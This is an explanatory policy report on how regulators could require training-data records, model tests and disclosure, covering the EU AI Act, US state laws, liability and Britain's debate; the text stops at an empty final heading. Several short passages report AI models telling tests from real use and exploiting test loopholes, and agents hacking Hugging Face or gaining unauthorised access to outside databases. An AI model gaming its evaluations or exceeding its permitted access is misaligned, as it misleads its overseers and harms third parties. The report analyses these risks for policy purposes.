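# What regulators could require of AI training data and model testing

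## What regulators can ask for before an AI tool is released

An AI tool is a product or service that runs on one or more AI models, such as software that ranks job applications, flags tumours on scans or answers questions in a chat window. The developer ("provider" in the European Union's AI Act) is the company or group that trains the model or builds the tool. A deployer is an organisation that uses the tool in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital.

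Most of these models learn from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by programmers. To build a model that assesses job applications, for instance, programmers give it past applications, or a large part of the public internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. Because there are no written rules to simply read, an official who wants to know how a tool will treat people needs other evidence, which can come from the training data, from tests, or from experience once people use the tool.

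Developers hold most of that evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, found that governments and the public know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models. Some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Rules on data and testing are meant to make companies disclose some of this information, or produce it if it doesn't exist yet.

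### From data collection to later updates

A small firm that sells a résumé-screening tool might license a general-purpose model rather than train one from scratch. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes six stages in developing one, and the résumé firm becomes involved only in the later stages.

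The company building a model starts by collecting data and cleaning it, which includes deleting duplicates and filtering out harmful material. At this point, a regulator can ask for a record of where the data came from and what the company removed. A year later, the company may only be able to give a poorer answer, because a list of deleted files is hard to reconstruct.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Regulators can usefully ask for the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers treat it as a rough sign of capability and usually use it to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

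In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reward the outputs they want. They typically alternate between refining and testing until the results satisfy them. Test results therefore exist well before release, and a regulator can ask for the early ones as well as the last. Post-training also adds new data, such as human ratings and artificially generated text, which a record of web pages alone would not include.

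The résumé firm starts work only after that, adding a scoring scale and a screen for recruiters. It may also train the model further on past hires. The finished screener is a tool built around a model. Similarly, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A model that did well in its developer's tests can do badly inside a particular tool, so a regulator who cares about hiring has to ask for a test of the finished screener.

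The most demanding option for regulators is pre-release approval, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority agrees. A milder option is to require that the developer have its documentation ready by the release date. The EU's AI Act, whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), takes the milder approach to technical documentation for sensitive tools. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for trials under real-world conditions. As a result, officials mostly do not oversee a European developer's work before release.

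After a tool is released, developers retrain it, connect it to new databases and fix what users complain about, so the version in use in June may differ from the version that passed its tests in January. The AI Act requires the developer of a sensitive tool to have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or gives the tool a new purpose. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the outset do not count. The résumé firm could retrain its screener every month under a documented plan without a new assessment, but it would need one before selling the same software to decide who gets fired.

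The split between companies creates a practical problem at every stage. The résumé firm cannot document data it has never seen, so the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the firms that build on them, including the type and origin of the training data.

### Three kinds of requirement

Requirements for training data and testing are easiest to understand when compared with rules about use. The AI Act, for example, forbids AI that infers the emotions of people at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who uses such software breaks the law even if its training data is flawless and its test scores are excellent.

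Data documentation is a written record of where training data came from, what it contains and how the developer processed it. It does not restrict how the tool can be used. The full record can be long and usually stays with the developer or officials. EU and Californian law require a short public version, called a training data summary.

An evaluation is a planned test of how a model or tool behaves under chosen conditions, with a stated method and measure. It differs from a use rule, which governs what people do with the tool. The test cases have to be separate from the training data, for the same reason that a teacher does not hand out the exam questions in advance. The AI Act also requires developers of the tools it treats as sensitive to set the measures and thresholds before testing. Suppose the résumé firm decides before the test that its screener may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified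 applicants in any group. A result of 9% is then a failure, whereas a firm that waited for the result could choose a threshold that the tool meets.

Disclosure means passing records or results to somebody outside the company, whether an official, a deployer or the public. It does not by itself forbid anything. Two common documents are the system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, and the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A regulator can require a test without requiring publication, and can also require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the developer's claims.

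Actual laws combine these types of requirement. Under a pure documentation rule, a developer could comply by recording in detail that its data was lopsided. For sensitive tools, the AI Act also requires the data to be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and as free of errors as possible. Inspectors use the developer's records to check whether the data meets that quality standard.

### Four harms and the evidence for them

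Which requirement helps depends on where a harm starts, and the following four start in quite different places.

| Harm | Where it starts | What could reveal it before release | What only use could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects one group more often | Past human ratings in the training data, or the cut-off score an employer picks | Pass rates by group in a test | Pass rates among each employer's real applicants |
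| A medical tool fails on patients unlike its training cases | Data from too narrow a set of patients | A record of who is in the data, then error rates by patient group | Errors at hospitals with other patients |
| An image model learns from illegal pictures | Data collection | Source records and a search of the files | Very little |
| A general-purpose model helps with cyberattacks | Training on ordinary code | Hacking tasks in a closed test environment | Whether attackers adopt it and get round its safeguards |

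Illegal pictures are the clearest case for inspecting training data, because copying them is already wrong, whatever the model later does. Testing a model's outputs is a poor way to find out whether it was trained on such pictures. A model that was may still refuse every improper request because it has a good filter, and a model trained only on lawful material may still produce an illegal image by combining things it learned. From 2 December 2026, a new ban in the AI Act will cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban depends on a system's purpose, what it can foreseeably produce and whether it has adequate safeguards, so a developer could comply with it and still be criminally liable for pictures in its training data.

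For the medical tool, a data record is a good start. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes the population on which a developer builds and tests a model from the population on which people use it. These populations can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, records for a disease may exist only for patients whom doctors thought sick enough to send for further screening, and data from Boston may not represent patients in Indianapolis. A record that lists patients by age, sex and hospital would expose such a gap, but somebody would have to test the tool and compare results across these groups to find out how much the gap matters.

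In a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, 900 resemble the training cases and 100 do not. The tool gets 45 of the 900 wrong (5%) and 30 of the 100 (30%). Its overall error rate is 7.5%, which may look acceptable. At a hospital where half the patients are unlike the training cases, the same tool would be wrong 17.5% of the time. If all the test patients had come from the hospital that supplied the training data, the test might not have revealed the 30% error rate.

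Hiring tools are harder to check, because their data can look fine. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it favours men. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the model learns from people's ratings of past candidates and the added ratings are skewed in the same way. A regulator who asked only for the number of men and women in his dataset would see a good balance and miss the skewed ratings.

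Testing a model can reveal bias that a headcount misses. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses data from one such test. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) took real résumés without names, added 80 names that signal Black men, Black women, white men or white women, and had language models screen the résumés against real job advertisements. Since the qualifications were equal, a consistent gap in results between the names points to the model as the cause.

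Another method is to compare the rates at which a tool selects applicants from different groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that pymetrics, a hiring-assessment product, selected 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's warning threshold of 0.8. The study also measures the ratio for each job, which can reveal disparities that a pooled ratio hides. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for a warehouse job, a ratio of 0.67. For an office job, it passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 65 of 100 Black applicants. The pooled rates are 55% and 52.5%, and the ratio is 0.95.

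Rejected applicants are poorly placed to discover any of this. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports one man's allegation that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Black job seekers have also brought claims against Workday, with a class-action hearing due in March 2027. An applicant sees only his own rejections, so settling these allegations requires comparing them with other applicants' results, using data from the developer and its customers.

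Regulators can tell almost nothing from the training data about whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because it learns to find security holes from the same code that teaches it to write programs. Defenders also want this skill as much as attackers do. Testers have to run the model on software with known flaws and count how many it finds. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) found 77% of the flaws in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025.

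A high score on such a test shows that the model has the skill, but a low score is weaker evidence because the testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. It also describes a wider "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in real use.

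Regulators can learn some things only after a tool is in use. An employer may treat a score that the developer meant as advice as a strict cut-off. Attackers may split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. Incident reports capture some of these problems, but raw counts mislead when some tools are used more than others. If one tool draws 40 complaints over 2 million decisions and another draws 10 over 100,000, the second tool's complaint rate is five times that of the first.

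*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that US crash reports alone can't show which company's self-driving cars are safer, because the reports don't adjust for how far each company's cars have driven. Even with mileage, a fair comparison has to match roads and conditions, and severe crashes are so rare that a statistical comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles. The operator often has the best data for this comparison but also has an interest in the result. Regulators can at least prepare for these problems before a tool is released. The AI Act requires high-risk tools to be able to log events automatically, and the documentation due before sale must include a plan for monitoring the tool afterwards.

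### The AI Act's two tracks and the other rule-makers

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include tools for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI in products such as medical devices where EU product law already requires an outside check. A tool for a listed use can be exempt if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet the data standards, write technical documentation, test before sale and complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the tool meets the rules. The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people later build with them. Developers of these models must keep documentation ready for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, inform the firms that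 build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training data summary. For most open-source models, only the last two duties apply. Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute, carry extra duties, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reports and cybersecurity. Both sets of rules are relevant to the résumé screener, because its maker is responsible for the tool and the company behind the underlying model is responsible for the model. The model duties already apply to new models, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

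In the United States, some states have written their own AI laws, including California's two disclosure laws. Federal agencies act within their existing fields. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. China requires companies to register many public generative AI services with the authorities, and a Chinese standard sets numerical limits on unlawful material in training data. Sector regulators cover AI in the products they already oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, reviews many medical devices that use AI before companies may sell them.

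## Choosing between voluntary commitments, liability and law

A government that wants better records and tests can rely on developers' promises, let people sue when a tool harms them, or impose a legal duty. The EU has mostly chosen legal duties. The US federal government relies largely on promises from the biggest AI companies, and British politicians disagree about what to do.

### The case for a mandate

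Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so even experts often can't check their claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

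Buyers can sometimes get better information by refusing to buy without it. The companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest, perhaps because their customers ask. But an employer has little reason to bargain on behalf of the applicants it turns down. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that developers and users can divide risks between them by contract, but neither has a contract with third parties, such as the owner of a server that an AI agent breaks into. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers pass liability on to deployers, who are often worse placed to spot or prevent harm.

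Competition discourages voluntary testing. Suppose two firms finish résumé screeners in the same week. One spends three months comparing error rates across groups, while the other starts selling immediately and signs 40 employers to three-year contracts. The firm that tested has a better product but fewer potential customers, so its managers may skip the tests next time. A law requiring these tests before sale would make both firms delay selling until they had done them.

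There is some evidence of such competitive pressure at the frontier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns and executives called for faster model testing in the months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That doesn't prove that competition caused the hack, but a minimum standard would constrain this kind of decision about testing.

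Experts also think some of the measures a mandate might contain would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which specialists rated 27 safety measures. In each of four risk areas, more than 60% agreed that outside audits and risk assessments before release, and the sharing of incident reports, would be effective. The survey covers opinion rather than results, and a measure can be effective without being required by law.

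### The case against

A law can lock in a poor method. The Transparency Index shows how quickly a sensible list of requirements can become outdated. Its researchers drew up 100 indicators in 2023 and used the same ones in 2024. For 2025 they kept only 9 unchanged, made 36 by revising, splitting or merging others, and wrote 55 new ones. Developers had earned points on some old indicators with useless answers, such as a statement that a language model can do "text generation". Other indicators predated practices that had since become important, such as training on artificially generated data. The researchers drafted and reviewed the new list in about four months, but if a legislature had written the 2023 list into a statute, developers might still have to report against it.

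Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting a general duty in the statute and leaving the test methods to an agency. Companies are then less certain what will count as compliance, and the agency needs staff who understand the technology.

Cost is another objection. If the required records and tests cost $400,000 per tool, a start-up with annual sales of $2 million spends a fifth of its revenue on each one. A company with sales of $20 billion spends 0.002%, and may welcome a rule that keeps small rivals out. Evidence on how hard disclosure is for small companies is mixed. Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google or Meta, came second and third in the 2025 index, so a small company can afford to be open. But one company that declined to take part told the researchers that its team was too busy. The usual remedy is to require less of low-risk tools.

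A national rule may also fail to reach the developers that matter most. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that companies in the United States and China build most of the most advanced models. Britain can set conditions for products sold there, but it can't stop a company in California from training a model or a criminal abroad from using one.

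### Making developers pay for harm

Liability, the main alternative to a mandate, lets developers choose their own tests but makes them pay for damage their systems cause. LawAI argues that liability scales automatically with risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to companies, which often know the cheapest effective ones. Under liability, officials also don't have to pick a test method that may soon be out of date.

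Liability works well when a victim can prove the cause. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a shop's computer and deletes its orders, causing a loss of $400,000, and logs record every command. For $50,000 a year, the developer could have added a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of such an accident from 20% to 5%. Its expected damages would fall from $80,000 to $20,000 a year. This $60,000 saving exceeds the price of the safeguard, so a developer that expects to be sued will buy it even if no regulator has thought of it.

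Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

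Liability works badly when many people each suffer a small loss. Imagine that a résumé screener wrongly rejects 20,000 people in a year, that each loses $300 on average, and that the developer could prevent this $6 million loss for $1 million. Few people will hire a lawyer over $300, and a single applicant can't show that they lost the job because of the tool rather than a stronger candidate. If 1% of them sue and win, the developer pays $60,000, much less than the cost of the fix. A class action can pool small claims, as the claimants against Workday hope to do, but claimants still need the data to show a pattern.

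Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $2 million because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore turn down a safeguard that cost $10 million a year and removed the risk entirely, even though society would gain five times that amount. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer would want test results before setting a premium.

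Liability can discourage testing, because a developer that tests for a danger and finds it has produced evidence that plaintiffs could use against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws lessons from older industries with severe risks, including nuclear power, where governance frameworks aim to prevent the "strategic overlooking" of hazards.

ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability, the "stick", with two other designs. The "carrot" gives companies immunity in return for steps such as outside audits and disclosure. Companies then no longer have a reason to avoid looking for dangers, but a victim of an audited company may get nothing, so a careless audit does a lot of harm. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims without a finding of fault. It would help people with small or hard-to-prove claims, but developers would have little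 reason to take care unless riskier ones paid more into the fund.

Mandates and liability also support each other. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes, which makes record-keeping important. A rule that requires logs and test records would therefore help the rejected applicants prove their case and help a careful developer defend itself. A discussion panel summarised in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposed six tools, including courts and rules for particular sectors.

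### What companies have done voluntarily

The most prominent voluntary commitment in the United States is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. According to Duball, the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether models behave as intended), and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked.

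The September text had no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same January date, according to the text quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

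These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but most are for preparatory steps. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the listed commitments don't include publishing their findings. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, including Amazon and all the Chinese companies.

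The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a longer record of voluntary disclosure about general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Researchers from Stanford and other universities award a company one point for each of 100 items that it discloses well enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 items concerned what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concerned the model and its release, and 36 concerned its use. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six important companies that did not. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion and gave companies a chance to respond.

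| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted a report | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None (researchers used public information) | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 |
| December 2025, the latest | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 |

The rise in 2024 suggests that public scoring can get companies to disclose more. The indicators were the same as in 2023, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Part of the rise came from a change in method, because the researchers began asking companies for unpublished information.

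The sharp fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed, several became stricter, and the companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney, the four newcomers. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 rather than 41. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, including OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, such as AI21 Labs, which published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

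The gaps between companies in the 2025 scores are more informative than the trend. On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose this much if it wants to. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than incentives across the industry. A regulator who relies on voluntary disclosure will therefore learn most from companies like IBM and very little from the most secretive ones.

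### The argument in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an expert body within the government, tests frontier models with their developers' consent, but no law obliges developers to use it. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would create a single regulator, ban some uses and require prior approval for some other high-risk systems. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that British regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

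In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal right of access to models and no power to halt their deployment. It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A common standard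 would stop companies from gaining an advantage by moving to the laxest country. Executives from Meta and Microsoft have told the human rights committee that they would welcome more harmonised rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The weakness of this approach is delay, because it depends on governments with very different interests, including that of a US president who opposes AI legislation at home.

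On 6 December, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty of independent testing before release. He fears that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it legislated (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also argues that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Others disagree. Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, says that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

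The strength of Reynolds's argument depends on the harm. A résumé screener harms British applicants through a product sold in Britain, so a British rule can protect them wherever the developer is based. If the developer withdraws the product instead of complying, employers lose a tool, but nobody is screened by an untested one. Cyberattacks are different, because an attacker abroad can use a model that was never on sale in Britain, while British defenders might have to do without it.

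The threat to leave is also more believable in some cases than in others. A company with British sales of $300 million a year is unlikely to give them up to avoid a $5 million test, though a six-month delay or a risk to its trade secrets might persuade it to leave. AISI is in a weaker position because a developer that stops showing it unreleased models loses no sales. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear developers would respond to a new regulator in this way.

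The British government has sometimes acted as though it could regulate foreign companies. In October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A power to inspect is narrower than a duty to test every frontier model, but a company could respond to either by withholding its models from Britain.

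### The evidence dilemma

Much of this disagreement is about timing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a method that doesn't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a required test would cost the industry $200 million a year, and there is a 50% chance that it works. If it works, it prevents $600 million of harm a year, a net gain of $400 million. If it doesn't, the $200 million is wasted. Suppose also that two years of research would settle the question. Over ten years, the expected results are:

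- $1 billion if the government requires the test now and never reconsiders.
- $1.6 billion if it waits two years and then requires the test only if it works.
- $1.8 billion if it requires the test now and drops it after two years if it has failed.

Acting early is better than waiting here only if the government repeals rules that fail. That is a good reason to give an early rule an expiry date or a compulsory review.

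The calculation also assumes that the evidence will arrive while the government waits, but developers hold much of it, and the Transparency Index suggests that many won't volunteer it. After two years without a rule, officials could be as uncertain as when they started. Ziosi presents California's frontier AI law as a solution, because it requires companies to disclose evidence about risks, which helps lawmakers write better rules later. A mistaken disclosure rule also tends to do less harm than a mistaken ban on release.

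Critics think this is too timid. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* objected that the expert report behind California's approach stopped "one step short of guardrails". Events have strengthened that objection. Ziosi notes that models have now exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical a year earlier. Waiting is also riskier for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies the way it can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own website.

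## Deciding which tools, companies and stages are covered

A government that requires records or tests has to say who must produce them. Lawmakers have used four criteria: what people use the tool for, how much computing power went into the model, how large the company is, and what the model can do. They also have to choose when the duty begins. That choice became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

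### Use

A use-based rule applies to any tool that affects a listed kind of decision, however simple the model inside it. The AI Act's high-risk list works this way, and so does a Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law covers technology that turns personal data into a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must tell deployers about the tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations.

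Colorado's AI law is narrower than the 2024 act it replaced. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the earlier act covered all "high risk" AI systems and made companies responsible for preventing algorithmic discrimination. Legislators dropped that duty before the act took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law covers only tools that "materially influence" a decision, and that a lawsuit by xAI could delay its start date.

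The words "materially influence" are open to dispute because a tool's influence depends on how the customer uses it. If a screening tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the ranking has effectively rejected the other 450 people. At another company using the same software, the recruiter reads all 500 applications before looking at the ranking, so the developer can argue that its tool had little influence. The developer may not know how each customer uses the tool.

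Use-based rules apply to tools that can seriously affect people's lives and exempt those that suggest songs or touch up photographs. New York City's hiring law is even narrower. But a list of covered uses misses those that lawmakers didn't foresee, and it works poorly for general-purpose models. A model that writes software may also help with a cyberattack, and a list limited to decisions about jobs and loans would miss both uses.

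### Training compute

Laws on the most capable models therefore usually start from training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is an approximation. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training procedure does about four more to work out how to correct it. Here are the results for two models:

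- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, so only the larger model gets the extra duties. Neither model counts as a frontier model in California or New York, where the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The larger model would need about 41 trillion training tokens to exceed that threshold.

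The EU also has a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is above it, but isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

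The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and the proxy is getting worse, partly because training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, developers could match a 2024 model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a 2026 model that took only 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

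Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem, but the formula leaves out the computing power a model uses while it works. A small model can gain some of a larger model's skill by learning from its answers, which takes little computing power. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, along with many harmless ones.

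### Revenue and measured capability

California and New York use both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. California uses the same revenue threshold, though the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices the state still has to make in carrying out its law.

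Regulators could use revenue to decide which companies are covered, since it is easy to check and large companies can afford the paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and earn only $80 million in its first year.

Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers worry about. The EU uses it alongside compute, and the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is under the 10^25 threshold. The Commission explains in an online answer about AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. But a company can't easily predict whether its model will be designated. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has wide discretion to judge whether a model matches "the most advanced models",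 a standard that will change as models improve.

A capability rule is also circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule requires testing it. A developer that wants to avoid the rule has little reason to test thoroughly. Regulators could require a low-cost screening test for every model above a low compute threshold, then full testing for the models that score well.

The table applies each kind of line separately to three imaginary products.

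| Product | Use: listed sensitive decisions | Compute: above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue: above $500 million | Capability: strong at hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener from a firm with sales of $2 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| General-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, strong at hacking, from a start-up with sales of $80 million | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| General-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, strong at hacking, from a company with sales of $5 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes |

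None of the three would bring its developer under the heaviest duties in California or New York, which apply only when both compute and revenue are high. Requiring both spares small companies, but each added condition gives products another way to fall outside the law. A law that applied when a product met any one threshold would have fewer gaps and cover many more companies.

### Modified models

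Companies often build on another company's model, and regulators have to decide when the result counts as a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's guideline, a company becomes a provider if it modifies a model using more than one-third of the original training compute, but its duties are limited to the modification.

Few companies will get near that threshold. Suppose the résumé firm trains the 70-billion-parameter model further on a million old applications of 1,000 tokens each. This takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula, or 1/15,000 of the original compute. The firm would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach one-third. It therefore has no duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, although its screener is still a high-risk system.

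A company may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. For models with systemic risk, Slaughter and May, another law firm, explains that the company can then use one-third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) as the threshold. For the 405-billion-parameter model, one-third of the actual training compute is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company therefore has a reason to ask for the original figure, because without it the threshold is almost four times lower.

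The one-third guideline works well for ordinary business changes but poorly for safety, because removing a model's safeguards often takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. In principle, the Commission could still treat the result as a new model, though whoever removed the safeguards is unlikely to report the change. Compute is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

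California and New York add the compute used in later training to the original total. A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and updates it with another 6 × 10^24 reaches 1.01 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. This stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into two smaller ones.

### Openly released models

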